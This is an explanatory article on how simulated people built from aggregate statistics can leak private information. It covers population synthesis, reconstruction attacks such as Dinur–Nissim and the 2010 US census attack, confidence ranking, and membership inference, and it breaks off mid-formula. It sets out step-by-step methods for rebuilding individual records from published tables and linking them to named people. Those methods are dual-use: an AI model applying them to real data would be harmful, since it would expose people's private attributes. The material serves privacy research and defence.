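# Privacy Leakage from Simulated People Built from Aggregate Statistics

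## How simulated people are built from statistics

Simulated people, also called synthetic agents, are computer models of individuals that researchers, companies and public bodies study in place of real people. Each agent has a persona, a profile of attributes such as age, sex, occupation and home district, which may be a row in a table or a page of prose. Fixed rules or a language model then produce the agent's behaviour and its answers to questions. Some builders copy personas from the records of particular people. Others work from aggregate statistics, which are numbers or summaries computed over a group, such as a count, a mean or a described pattern of behaviour. Because the groups consist of real people, their privacy is at stake even when the builder never sees an individual record.

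### Uses, and the preference for statistics

Transport modellers have worked with synthetic populations since the 1990s, and language models have since brought in other fields. *GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026) simulates daily travel in Berlin with agents whose transport choices come from a language model. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Shopify, which hosts online shops, uses to send simulated shoppers through two designs of a store before any customer sees the new one. Clients of the start-up Simile survey simulated consumers. The American pharmacy group CVS Health used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) examines the focus groups of synthetic voters that political campaigns can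 now hold.

Sources disagree about how accurately the agents represent people. Simile puts the accuracy of its twins at 85–99%, but *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center experiment in which synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Poor accuracy does not protect privacy, because an agent can misjudge its supposed neighbours' politics and still contain an exact count about a small village.

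Builders prefer statistics to raw logs partly because statistics are easier to get. Census offices publish tables but withhold individual records. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, cite limited resources and privacy as the obstacles to using real population data, and propose sampling profiles from population statistics to avoid both. Census tables also cover every neighbourhood, while a survey reaches some thousands of households. Finally, a persona has to fit into a language model's prompt, so a shop with millions of logged clicks has to summarise them whether or not it cares about privacy.

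The privacy argument itself is short: a builder who never holds a record cannot leak one.

### From records to agents

An invented clinic has 100 patients, and its patient table has one row per person, with columns for age, sex, postcode and diagnosis. An outsider can easily know a neighbour's age, sex and postcode. Attributes like these, which help identify a person without giving a name, are called quasi-identifiers.

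If the clinic counted the rows for every combination of the four columns, it would have the joint distribution, which is the share of the population in each combination of several attributes. With exact ages and full postcodes, nearly every combination that occurred would contain one patient, so the joint distribution would be the patient table in another layout. Clinics and census offices therefore usually publish margins, which are tables of counts over a few of the attributes, such as age by sex, summed over the rest.

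A builder who has only the margins estimates a joint distribution that agrees with them and then draws profiles from it at random. One draw might give a 71-year-old woman with diabetes in the northern postcode. She is a plausible patient, but the clinic may or may not have one like her.

In *GenWorld*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic population for the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima. For each census tract, they fitted a table of age by gender to the census totals, drew individuals from it, and picked an exact age at random within each person's age band. They grouped the individuals into households to match the tract's published household sizes, assigned jobs to match the total for each occupation, and placed the households in real residential buildings. The result was 196,608 synthetic residents in 89,988 private households. Each resident's exact age comes from a random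 draw, and the block they live in comes from an allocation rule.

A language model can then turn the bare profile into a character. Bai and colleagues drew skeleton profiles from an old and much-used file of US census data and had the model DeepSeek add life experiences, interests and habits. The same model then played each character and answered a 120-item personality questionnaire. When the researchers repeated the test 300 times, scores were steadier for fuller personas. The characters were also easier to tell apart. For one pair whose results had overlapped almost entirely, a clustering score rose from 0.08 to 0.92, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. Builders therefore have a reason to add detail. The model makes up the detail at this stage, so a persona can look far more like a particular person than the statistics behind it justify.

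The last step is to simulate the residents' behaviour. Asking a language model what each of 200,000 residents decides to do every quarter of an hour would take 19.2 million calls per simulated day. GenWorld instead has the model score possible activities from 0 to 10 in advance, for broad types of person and situation. It averages the scores over repeated questions and converts them into a table of probabilities, from which it draws each resident's day. The prompts contain only coarse bands, never a resident's full profile.

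### Fitting the joint distribution

The result depends heavily on how the builder gets from margins to a joint distribution. Suppose the clinic publishes two margins, one showing that 60 patients are under 65 and 40 are 65 or older, and the other showing that 30 have diabetes and 70 do not. Neither gives the number of patients under 65 with diabetes, which could be anything from 0 to 30.

Iterative proportional fitting, a common method in population synthesis, starts from a seed, a first guess at the full table that often comes from a survey. The method multiplies every cell in a row by the published row total divided by the current row total, then does the same for the columns. It repeats these two steps until the row and column totals both match the published figures.

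| Step | Under 65, diabetes | Under 65, none | 65 and over, diabetes | 65 and over, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed from the survey | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Scale age groups to 60 and 40 | 12 | 48 | 16 | 24 |
| Scale diagnoses to 30 and 70 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 17.1 | 23.3 |
| Scale age groups again | 13.0 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 23.1 |
| After further rounds | 13.0 | 47.0 | 17.0 | 23.0 |

The survey had 50 people in each age group, so the first step multiplies the younger cells by 60/50 and the older cells by 40/50. This gives 28 people with diabetes instead of 30, so the next step multiplies the diabetes cells by 30/28 and the cells without diabetes by 70/72. The age totals are then slightly off, at 59.5 and 40.5, but repeating both steps shrinks the error each time.

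Scaling does not change the odds ratio, the usual measure of association in such a table. It is (10 × 30) / (40 × 20) = 0.375 in both the seed and the final table. The clinic's tables fix the totals, and the survey supplies the link between age and diabetes. The estimate of 13 younger diabetics therefore contains no information about the clinic's patients beyond the two published margins. If all 30 diabetics at the clinic were over 65, the method would still estimate 13 younger diabetics.

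When there is no seed, maximum entropy selects the most even of all the joint distributions that agree with the published tables. This distribution has no links between attributes except those that the tables require. For the clinic, it makes age and diabetes independent, so the younger diabetic cell contains 60 × 30 / 100 = 18 patients.

A population built on false assumptions of independence behaves oddly, so builders add tables that count attributes together. If the clinic also published age by diabetes, the true count would replace the estimate. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) recommends joint constraints for this reason. Builders also add more attributes. The people in *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) have eight, including age, last diploma, household size and number of cars, and the study calls eight or more standard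 practice. Its categories allow more than 17 million combinations. In an accurate table at that resolution, a great many real people would be the only person in their cell, so the demand for realism also pushes the data towards describing individuals.

GenWorld uses iterative proportional fitting to adjust the cells of a table, while the study of Italian inner areas uses a variant that adjusts the weights of real survey records until the weighted totals match each municipality's census margins. The study then draws records in proportion to their weights, for instance 500 older people per municipality, and can draw the same record many times. This variant starts much closer to real people because each synthetic resident begins as a copy of a respondent's row.

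### How far the inputs are from a person

Builders use "aggregate" and "population statistics" for inputs that vary widely in how closely they describe individuals. Published official tables, such as the census tabulations behind GenWorld, describe individuals least closely. A statistical office has chosen the categories, and anyone can inspect the numbers that an attacker would use. Even so, a tract-level table can have a cell with only one household.

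Simulated people can also be built from tables computed inside a company, as in SimGym, whose pipeline uses several levels of detail. Shopify's engineers describe each shop visit by figures such as its duration, searches, products viewed and money spent, and sort the visits into five clusters. GPT-5 receives a summary of the products that visitors in each cluster viewed or bought, and lists up to ten typical categories. The pipeline then moves from group data to individual visits, picking the real visits nearest the centre of each cluster, as many as there are agents to create, and combining them by buyer. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same system, lists the contents of the buyer summaries as number of visits, rates of adding to the cart and purchasing, average order values, and a history of products. The language model uses these to score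 five traits, including price sensitivity, which depends on the gap between the highest price a buyer looked at and the average price that buyer paid.

A shopper persona may therefore rest on one customer's history, even though the pipeline begins with clusters. Across 50 shops, the full personas predicted the direction of real customers' response to a redesign 77% of the time, compared with 44% for personas without the buyer traits. Li and colleagues at Shopify describe building personas from such data as privacy-sensitive and call for safeguards, including a minimum group size.

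Some builders work mainly from patterns abstracted from a private corpus, rather than from its records or statistics. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build SopriBench, a test set that measures how much software can infer about someone from public posts. Annotators gathered 318 personal accounts, with 11,243 posts, from Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote. The researchers could hardly publish real accounts labelled with health or home address, so the annotators described them in structured fields. For each post, they recorded the situation and what carried the clue, such as a ticket, map or work badge. They also recorded whether the clue to a private attribute was explicit or implicit, and how a user's posts combined, as when a repeated commute and a favourite café together narrow down a home. The researchers kept these fields and some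 overall counts, and left out all text, images, usernames, links and inferred profiles.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 50 fictional users from sampled fields, each with 28 private attributes and ten posts. The prompt forbade copying from any real user, and when a clue needed a real place, the builders chose one independently of the corpus. These steps remove the easy ways to trace a fictional user to a real account. The remaining risk is harder to judge because a pattern described in words, unlike a cell in a table, may not include a count of the people it came from. An unusual combination of a boarding pass, a particular illness and a weekly rehearsal could come from a single account, and the protection depends on how broadly the annotators worded their fields.

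Per-user summary statistics aggregate only one person's actions. For example, *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators* (Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduced card transactions to 27 figures for each of 2,000 simulated cardholders. With real customers, each set of figures would describe one customer.

Profiles that copy whole survey answers are closer still to real people. GTA describes its Berlin agents as reflecting population statistics, but it builds them from a nationwide German mobility survey in which every anonymised record has a weight. It scales the weights to the target population, converts them to whole numbers and copies each record that many times. A language model then writes a persona around the copied attributes. For places where only marginal totals exist, GTA uses iterative proportional fitting instead. A single profile can also combine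 approaches. *Animarium* (Degli Esposti, 2026) draws the demographics of synthetic Italians from published tables, then gives each of them 23 answers from a single survey respondent.

### Four kinds of leak

If the clinic publishes a set of tables and a contractor builds simulated patients from them, an attacker might try any of four things.

Reconstruction means recovering the individual records the clinic used to compute its statistics. If one table shows a single patient over 90 and another shows one case of Parkinson's disease in that age band, the attacker can infer that this patient has Parkinson's, and so recover part of their record without seeing the patient table.

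Membership inference means deciding whether a given person's record was in the source data. If the data came from an addiction clinic, an attacker who learned that a neighbour's record was included would know that the neighbour was a patient there, even without learning anything else from the record.

Attribute inference means predicting a hidden attribute of a person from the released data and attributes the attacker already knows. An employer who knows an employee's age, sex and postcode might guess the employee's diagnosis by looking at the simulated patients who match on all three.

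Re-identification means linking a released or reconstructed record to a named real person. The row for the patient over 90 has no name, but if the clinic serves one village, the electoral roll may list only one person who fits.

An attacker can combine them by reconstructing a row, attaching a name to it and reading the diagnosis. They also occur separately. The employer can guess without a row, and the guess may be wrong.

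Discarding the records may not remove the privacy risk. A simulated patient can reveal only what the statistics or the language model's training data already contained about a real one, but that may be a lot. The clinic's true patient list must match every count it publishes, so each additional table of counts rules out some of the other possible lists. With enough tables, very few candidates may remain.

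## Reconstruction: working back from tables to records

Every statistic about a list of people is an equation that the list must satisfy. If the clinic reports a mean age of 52 for its 100 patients, their ages add up to 5,200. If it reports 30 patients with diabetes, exactly 30 rows of its patient table contain that diagnosis. An attacker can write down all these equations and search for lists of people that satisfy them. The true list is always among the solutions, so if the search finds only one, the attacker has the records.

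### Solving a small table

Suppose a statistical office reports that the three residents of a hamlet have a mean age of 40 and a median age of 35, with ages counted in whole years. Their ages must then add up to 120, and the middle resident must be 35, so the ages of the youngest and oldest add up to 85. The youngest can be any age from 0 to 35, which leaves 36 possible sets of ages.

The office then publishes a table of sex by age band, which shows one man aged 60 to 64, one woman under 25 and one woman aged 35 to 39. The man is the oldest resident, and the woman under 25 is the youngest. Since their ages add up to 85, he is between 61 and 64 and she is between 21 and 24, which leaves four possible sets of ages. The office then reports that the mean age of the women is 29. The two women's ages add up to 58 and one of them is 35, so the other is 23 and the man is 62.

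| Published so far | Sets of ages that fit |
|---|---|
| Mean 40, median 35 | 36, from (0, 35, 85) to (35, 35, 50) |
| Also the counts by sex and age band | 4: (21, 35, 64), (22, 35, 63), (23, 35, 62), (24, 35, 61) |
| Also the mean age of the women, 29 | 1: (23, 35, 62) |

Of the published figures, only the median is anyone's actual age. Rounding the means would give limited protection. If the office had rounded both to whole years, with halves going up, six sets of ages would fit instead of one, but in all six the man is between 61 and 64 and the younger woman is 22 or 23.

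Reconstructing larger groups takes a computer, but not a powerful one. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale worked through a fictional block of seven people in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners. The statistical office in their example collects age, sex, race and marital status, which gives 28 unknowns, and it withholds every figure based on one or two people. One line of its table reports three males with a median age of 30 and a mean of 44, which cuts the possible combinations of their ages from 317,750 to 30. The whole table can be written as a logical formula with 6,755 true-or-false variables. A free solver took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop to find a list of residents that fits the table, and no other list fits.

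If two of the statistics are removed, eight lists of residents fit the rest of the table. Four of the seven residents appear in all eight lists, with the same age, sex, race and marital status each time. An attacker can therefore be certain about some people without having a unique solution for the whole group.

### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

An office might try to protect its residents by adding a small error to every count it publishes. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this gives little protection when there are many counts. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) quotes a textbook's summary of the result: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

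The theorem concerns n people, each with a secret bit b that is 1 or 0, for instance whether the person has diabetes. The attacker knows other things about them, such as age and postcode, and uses these to describe groups. For each group S, the office gives the answer

a(S) = (sum of b over the people in S) + e(S), where |e(S)| ≤ E.

Here e(S) is the error in that answer and E is the largest error the office allows itself.

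Suppose first that the office answers for all 2ⁿ possible groups. The attacker picks any list of bits that agrees with every answer to within E. That list is wrong about at most 4E people. To see why, note that the people who have diabetes but are marked healthy on the list form one of the groups. The true count for this group is its size, and the list's count is zero. Both are within E of the office's answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people as diabetic. In a population of 1,000 with errors of up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 people right.

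No office answers 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, so the practical version of the attack uses far fewer. The attacker asks about groups chosen at random, each containing about half the population. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, then finds a number between 0 and 1 for each person that fits the answers, and the attacker rounds it to 0 or 1. "Too many" answers means roughly as many counts as there are people. Cohen and colleagues put the number at a constant times n, while *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) gives the original theorem as a constant times n log² n. "Too accurately" means with errors well below √n. If the errors are at most E, and E is in that range, the result is wrong about a number of people on the order of E². For a town of 10,000, √n is 100, so errors of up to 10 would leave the attacker wrong about 100 residents, give or take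 a constant factor.

The square root comes from the way random differences add up. Suppose the attacker's list is wrong about d people. A random group contains about half of them, and the list's count for that group typically differs from the true count by at least about √d / 2, much as the number of heads in d coin tosses differs from d / 2. Once that gap is too big for the office's errors to explain, the attacker will be able to rule the list out using one of the random groups. The remaining lists are wrong about no more than roughly E² people.

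Errors above √n stop this attack. If the office counted a random half of the population and doubled the results, its errors would be about √n, and no attacker could recover the secrets of people it never counted. But the people it did count would have no formal protection. Cohen and colleagues use this example to warn that a release can resist reconstruction and still violate privacy.

Census tables do not describe random groups, so the theorem does not obviously apply to them. Counts for combinations of a few attributes, such as people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, are varied enough for reconstruction to work, but a histogram of one attribute is not. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) points out that fixed tables fall under the theorem in principle if they have enough cells. An efficient attack still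 works when a quarter of the answers are badly wrong. However, *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that the theorem does not make every database recoverable, because many different databases may agree with the same published outputs. Whether a particular set of tables is detailed enough for reconstruction has to be tested.

One such test attacked Diffix, a commercial system that lets analysts query private data and adds noise to each answer. Diffix adds more noise to longer queries, so the attack in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) chose groups that a short query could describe. It targeted four ranges of client numbers, one of which contained 73 entries. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, less than half of √73 (about 8.5). The linear program recovered the data in all four ranges without error.

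### Recovering the tables from the agents

Releasing simulated people instead of tables gives an attacker nearly the same equations. Suppose one cell of a joint distribution holds 1 person in a town of 10,000, and the builder's fitted model preserves that cell exactly. Each sampled agent then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into the cell. A sample of 10 million agents will contain about 1,000 from that cell, with a standard deviation of about 32, roughly the square root of the expected number. If the real cell were empty, the sample would contain none. If it held two people, the sample would contain about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The attacker can therefore divide the sample count by 1,000 and round to recover the original count.

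More generally, with r agents for every real person, a cell of c people produces about r × c agents, with a standard deviation of about √(r × c). Neighbouring counts are r agents apart, and three standard deviations fit within half that distance when r is at least 36 × c. With 1,000 agents per person, an attacker can read off every count up to about 27 almost without error. Larger counts have small errors. The estimate for a count of 2,500 is typically off by 1.6 people, which is very accurate by the standard of the Dinur–Nissim theorem for a town where √n is 100.

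A single population of 10,000 agents reveals less. A cell with one real person will be empty 37% of the time, and a cell with two will contain just one agent 27% of the time, so the attacker cannot tell from the number of agents whether a cell has one real person or two. But an agent in a cell does show that at least one real person is there, provided that the model keeps empty cells empty. Many builders also rely less on random sampling. GenWorld, the synthetic version of Higashihiroshima, assigned jobs to match the published total for each occupation, so counting its residents by occupation gives the census figures.

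An attacker can recover only information the model contains. If the contractor had only the clinic's two margins and the survey, an attacker who sampled a billion simulated patients could recover the contractor's estimate of 13 younger diabetics very precisely, but not the clinic's true count. The attacker could also recover the survey's odds ratio, which is a leak if the survey was private. If the clinic had given the contractor its true count of younger diabetics, the same sampling would reveal that count instead.

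Agents built from public tables therefore reveal nothing new about the people in them, since an attacker could have downloaded the tables. Agents built from unpublished tables release those tables to anyone who can sample enough agents. A company that sells access to simulated customers built from internal counts is in effect publishing the counts, with an accuracy that depends on how many agents a client may draw. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about official data. Some people had proposed that the Census Bureau release synthetic records for its American Community Survey in place of tables, but an attacker could compute the tables from those records and use them for reconstruction as before.

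An attacker can also skip the tables and work from the synthetic rows. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, compared fourteen such attacks on thirteen ways of producing a protected or synthetic table, using five datasets. Their attacker sees the released table and a few of the target's quasi-identifiers, and predicts the target's other attributes, for example by training a classifier on the released rows. This is closer to attribute inference than to solving equations, and most of the success came from patterns in the population. Still, the choice of generator changed the results far more than the choice of attack did. For six generators that add noise to protect people, reducing the noise beyond a certain point gave the attacker no further help, because each generator could represent only part of the data's structure.

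### The attack on the 2010 United States census

The largest test of reconstruction used tables from the 2010 U.S. census, which counted 308.7 million people. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. It considered individual records risky to publish and tables fairly safe. Its public file of records covered only a tenth of the population and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people, but its tables went down to the census block, which can have a single resident. The main protection for both was swapping, in which the Bureau exchanged the records of some households with those of households elsewhere before it counted anything.

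*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to reconstruct records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from 34 of the published tables. Most of the tables cover blocks, and the rest cover census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents. The tables contain about 5 billion independent counts for inhabited areas, or 16 for each person in the country. That is a great many by the Dinur–Nissim standard, and the only errors in the counts came from swapping.

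The attack can be done by hand for a block with one resident, because one table gives the resident's race, another gives sex and age band, and a third shows whether the resident is Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers treated the number of people of each type as an unknown whole number and wrote every published count as a sum of these unknowns. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then looked for whole numbers that satisfied all the equations. Two of the tables together give the number of males and females in each of 38 age bands in every block, so the solver always got sex and age band right. Any uncertainty was in race and ethnicity, which have 126 possible combinations, and in exact age within a band.

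The researchers also worked out how far an attacker could trust the result. For each block, they had the solver look for the two most different solutions that matched every table. With age given in bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. Nationwide, no alternative solution could differ from theirs in more than 20.1% of records. An attacker can repeat this check with public data alone. With 32 tables, 83 million people lived in blocks with only one solution, and adding two tables on race raised that to 97 million.

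A unique solution reproduces the swapped file, so the researchers next compared the reconstructed records with the real census responses. They found that 91.9% of the records matched a real response on every attribute when age was grouped into bands, and 46.6% did when exact age was used. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the match rate with age bands fell to 74.0%, because the Bureau had swapped so many of those households.

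The attacker needs a separate file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to put names to the records. The simulated attacker links this file to the reconstructed records by block, sex and age, then adds the race and ethnicity from those records to it. The attack linked 166.1 million people using commercial files bought around 2010, and got the race and ethnicity of 68.48 million of them right. Using the best conceivable file, which the researchers extracted from the census itself, it linked 267.8 million people and got 208.5 million right.

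Earlier versions of these results had already caused a public dispute. The blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) gives the worst case at the time as roughly 180 million confirmed matches, or 58% of the population. It reports that John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". The attack was the Bureau's main argument for using differential privacy in the 2020 census.

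### How much would guessing achieve?

Census blocks are fairly uniform, so someone who has never seen the tables can guess a lot about their residents. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) measured how much in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex, then drew new random combinations of age and sex and looked for them in the blocks. They found a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 77.8% of the time, so guessing should match all four attributes in about 0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9% of cases. The Bureau had reported a match rate of 46.48% for its reconstruction. That rate also rose with block size, as expected if the matches were due to chance, whereas reconstruction should match better in smaller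 blocks.

Abowd and colleagues object to how the simulation counts matches. If it guesses a 30-year-old man three times and the block has one such man, Ruggles and Van Riper count three matches. The Bureau's procedure counts one, because it removes a real record once it has been matched. The 46% figure also makes the attack look weaker than it is, since most of the failures got the age band right but missed the exact year. Ruggles and Van Riper give the same explanation for the smallest blocks, where the Bureau's success rate of about 20% is what a random choice within a five-year band would produce. Their own random guesses, which had no band to start from, got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time in those blocks. They also write that one published table can easily be rearranged into individual records with near-perfect accuracy. Neither side denies that the tables amount to records with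 ages in bands, but they disagree about whether such records expose anyone.

The objection about guessing is strongest against the re-identification results. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, took the Bureau's worst case, in which the attacker knows a person's address, age and sex, and infers race and ethnicity with 75% precision for 85% of people. He then guessed that everyone belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block, which requires only an address, and got 75% precision for 98% of people. He used a version of the 2010 tables to which the Bureau had already applied its new protection, so the protection did not prevent the guess. In his view it was never supposed to, since one purpose of a census is to let people learn what a neighbourhood is like. He also argues that reconstruction may mean little by itself,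 since anyone can rebuild a table with thousands of rows and a single column for sex from the two totals without reducing anyone's privacy.

Abowd and colleagues later ran both kinds of guess through their own procedure. The table shows how often each method was right about the race and ethnicity of the people it linked. The last two columns cover a much smaller group of people who live in blocks with a unique solution, are the only person of their sex and age band on the block, and do not have the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity.

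| Source of race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, best file | Unlike their neighbours, commercial file | Unlike their neighbours, best file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Block's most common combination | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the headline numbers. With the commercial file, an attacker who ignored the reconstruction and always guessed the most common combination would have been correct 76.27 million times, compared with 68.48 million using the reconstruction. The tens of millions of confirmed matches therefore mostly reflect how alike neighbours are.

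Guessing the majority fails for the smaller group, such as the one Asian resident on a block with nine White residents. Without that resident's census form, the tables would show no Asian person on the block, so an attacker who gets this resident right must be using the resident's own answer. With the best file, 3.36 million people fell into this group. The attack linked 2.42 million of them and was correct for 2.30 million. With the commercial file, it was correct for 560,000. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) describe the revised result as 95% precision on 0.3% of the population. They note that the Bureau's researchers only approximated the ideal comparison, because removing each person in turn and repeating the whole exercise would have taken too much computation. They still count high precision on a small share of people as a real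 vulnerability, and criticise measures that hide it in an average.

Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* argues that there are practically infinitely many possible reconstructions, each assigning different identities to the records, so the Bureau's matches rest on an arbitrary choice. Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer raised a similar concern in 2023. Abowd and colleagues answer that the number of solutions matters less than how much they differ. A block may have thousands of solutions that disagree only about the exact ages of a dozen residents within their age bands. This answer is convincing for the 97 million people in blocks with a unique solution on age bands. It is weaker elsewhere, and it gives no certainty about exact ages beyond 21, where the bands begin to cover more than one year. A unique solution also can't distinguish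 two men in the same age band, so the strongest results concern people who are alone in their band. Even for them, swapping may have put the wrong household on the block.

Ruggles and Van Riper add that outsiders can already find age, sex, race and home ownership in voter rolls and property records, and they doubt that anyone would go to so much trouble to get them. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that census tables also cover matters people may want to keep private, such as same-sex marriage, adopted children, older people living alone and homes with more occupants than the lease allows. Their attack did not use the household tables where most of these appear.

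### Ranking reconstructed records by confidence

A reconstruction with errors is still useful to an attacker who can tell which records are probably right. Dick and colleagues judge this by running a reconstruction program many times and ranking the records by how often they appear. Each run starts from a random dataset D′ and adjusts it step by step to bring its statistics as close as possible to the published ones. It does this by making the distance ‖Q(D′) − Q(D)‖ small, where D is the private dataset and Q(D) the list of published statistics. The program then rounds the result to proper records. Because the starting point, the steps and the rounding involve chance, each run produces a somewhat different dataset.

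The reasoning behind the ranking is Bayesian. If each run drew at random from all the datasets that match the published statistics, weighted by their prior plausibility, then the share of runs containing a record would estimate the probability that the record is real. The researchers have no proof that their program draws this way. They rely on experiments in which records that appeared more often were more often real.

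To check whether their attack did better than guessing, the researchers built rival rankings for each experiment from people sampled across the nation, state, county, tract and, for the smallest areas, block. The county ranking does about as well as an attacker who knows only what people in the county are like. For the most local ranking, they split the data in half, attacked one half, and ranked records by how common they were in the other. No real attacker would have such good background knowledge. The true census records are confidential, so they used a synthetic file that the Census Bureau had released to resemble them. They tested 50 tracts, one from each state, and 300 blocks.

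Starting from random records, the attack beat every rival ranking on the tracts except the most local one. When the researchers left out the block and tried to recover only the other attributes, more than 90% of the top candidates were real, for lists up to half as long as the number of distinct records in the data. They then started the program from the most local rival's data, giving the attack the same background knowledge, and it beat that rival too, even with the block included. The gain over the rival can only have come from the published statistics. Because of a flaw in the synthetic file, an unusually large number of records appear exactly five times in a block or tract, so a copy usually turns up in both halves. This helps the most local rival, so the comparison was, if anything, tilted against the attack, though the absolute success rates may differ on real data.

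The attack also works on records with more attributes than the census's short list. The researchers repeated it on American Community Survey data for the five largest states, with 16 to 21 attributes per person, assuming that an office had published every table of two or of three attributes. The attack again beat rankings drawn from the same population. All the experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

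The program at the core of the attack comes from research on generating synthetic data. A builder of simulated people and an attacker both look for a set of records that agrees with some tables. The attacker only has to repeat the search and count how often each record appears. Someone with several synthetic populations, each fitted independently to the same accurate tables, could count recurring records in the same way. An agent with an unusual profile that appears in many of the populations gives more reason to suspect a match with a real person than one that appears once.

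### Certain facts from a table that cannot be solved

The 34 census tables contain enough detail to determine most blocks completely. An office could respond by publishing less, so that many lists fit its tables. *Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies which facts remain certain in that case. For example, in the hamlet, four sets of ages were possible before the office published the mean age of the women, but all four contained a woman of 35 and a man between 61 and 64. An attacker who could not tell which set was correct could still have been certain of those two facts.

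The researchers look for claims of the form "exactly one household on this block has these attributes". They first have a solver generate 100 different sets of households that agree with all the published counts, and keep the claims that hold in every set. Some other set might still violate a claim, so for each one they have the solver search for a set that agrees with the counts but violates the claim. If no such set exists, the claim must be true of the real block.

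They tested this on household records, which have ten columns, including the household's size and type, whether it rents or owns, and the householder's age band, race and ethnicity. The 621 published counts for each block cover at most four columns at a time. The researchers again used a synthetic file from the Bureau as the ground truth, and chose 500 blocks of typical size, with about ten households each. No block had a unique solution, so an attacker using the approach of Abowd and colleagues could not have been certain of any record.

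Even so, about 40% of the blocks contained at least one household that the method could single out with certainty on eight of the ten columns, and over 80% contained one that it could single out on six. The method could single out about one in ten households on eight columns, just over a quarter on six, and only 13 of roughly 4,900 on all ten. A neighbour could easily identify the household in one of the verified claims, which describes a renting household of four with a cohabiting couple, at least one child, nobody over 65, and a Native American householder between 15 and 24.

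Liu and colleagues also tested whether background knowledge of the area could explain their results, and it does not. For each claim, they computed the chance that it would hold in a block of the same size drawn at random from the surrounding tract or state. The median chance was under 2% in nearly all cases, apart from the few claims that covered all ten columns, and no claim had a chance above 50%.

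They then withheld some counts from the attacker, using the 250 blocks with exactly ten households. With all counts available, the method singled out 669 households on six columns. Without the counts equal to 1, it singled out 249. Without the zeros, which make up about nine tenths of all counts, it singled out 460. Without either the zeros or the ones, it singled out 47 households on six columns and nine on eight columns, even though every remaining count covered at least two households.

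## Membership inference: was this person in the data?

A data holder can stop an attacker from rebuilding its records by publishing few enough counts, but those counts may still reveal whether a particular person was in the data. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017) note in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that membership inference can work where reconstruction is provably impossible.

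Researchers define membership inference as a game. A referee flips a coin and puts either the target's record or a stranger's into the source data. The data holder computes its release, which may be a table or a file of synthetic agents. The attacker gets the release and the target's record, usually knows what the surrounding population looks like, and has to decide whether the target was in the data. Guessing is right half the time. Many studies report the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member of the data higher than a random outsider. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

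The attacker already has the target's record and learns only whether it was in the data, so the harm depends on what membership reveals. A spouse might want to know whether someone's record is behind a dating app's statistics, and a lender might want to know whether it is behind a profile of a gambling site's heaviest users. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that checks its applicants against a hospital's synthetic cancer data. Membership in a full census reveals nothing, because everyone is in it. Membership in a census table about a subgroup, such as people living in hostels, does reveal something, because only some people belong to that subgroup.

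Auditors also use the attack as a general test of a release's privacy, even when revealing membership would do no harm. If nobody can tell whether a record was in the source data, the release can't reveal much that is specific to that record. For this reason, *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) treats the success of membership inference as an upper bound on the success of reconstruction and attribute inference.

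### A test that needs only frequencies

Suppose the clinic publishes the share of its n patients who have each of d yes-or-no attributes, and the attacker knows the same shares for the surrounding population. For each attribute, let p be the population's share, q the clinic's share, and y either 1 or 0 depending on whether the target has the attribute. The attacker computes

T = sum over all d attributes of (y − p)(q − p).

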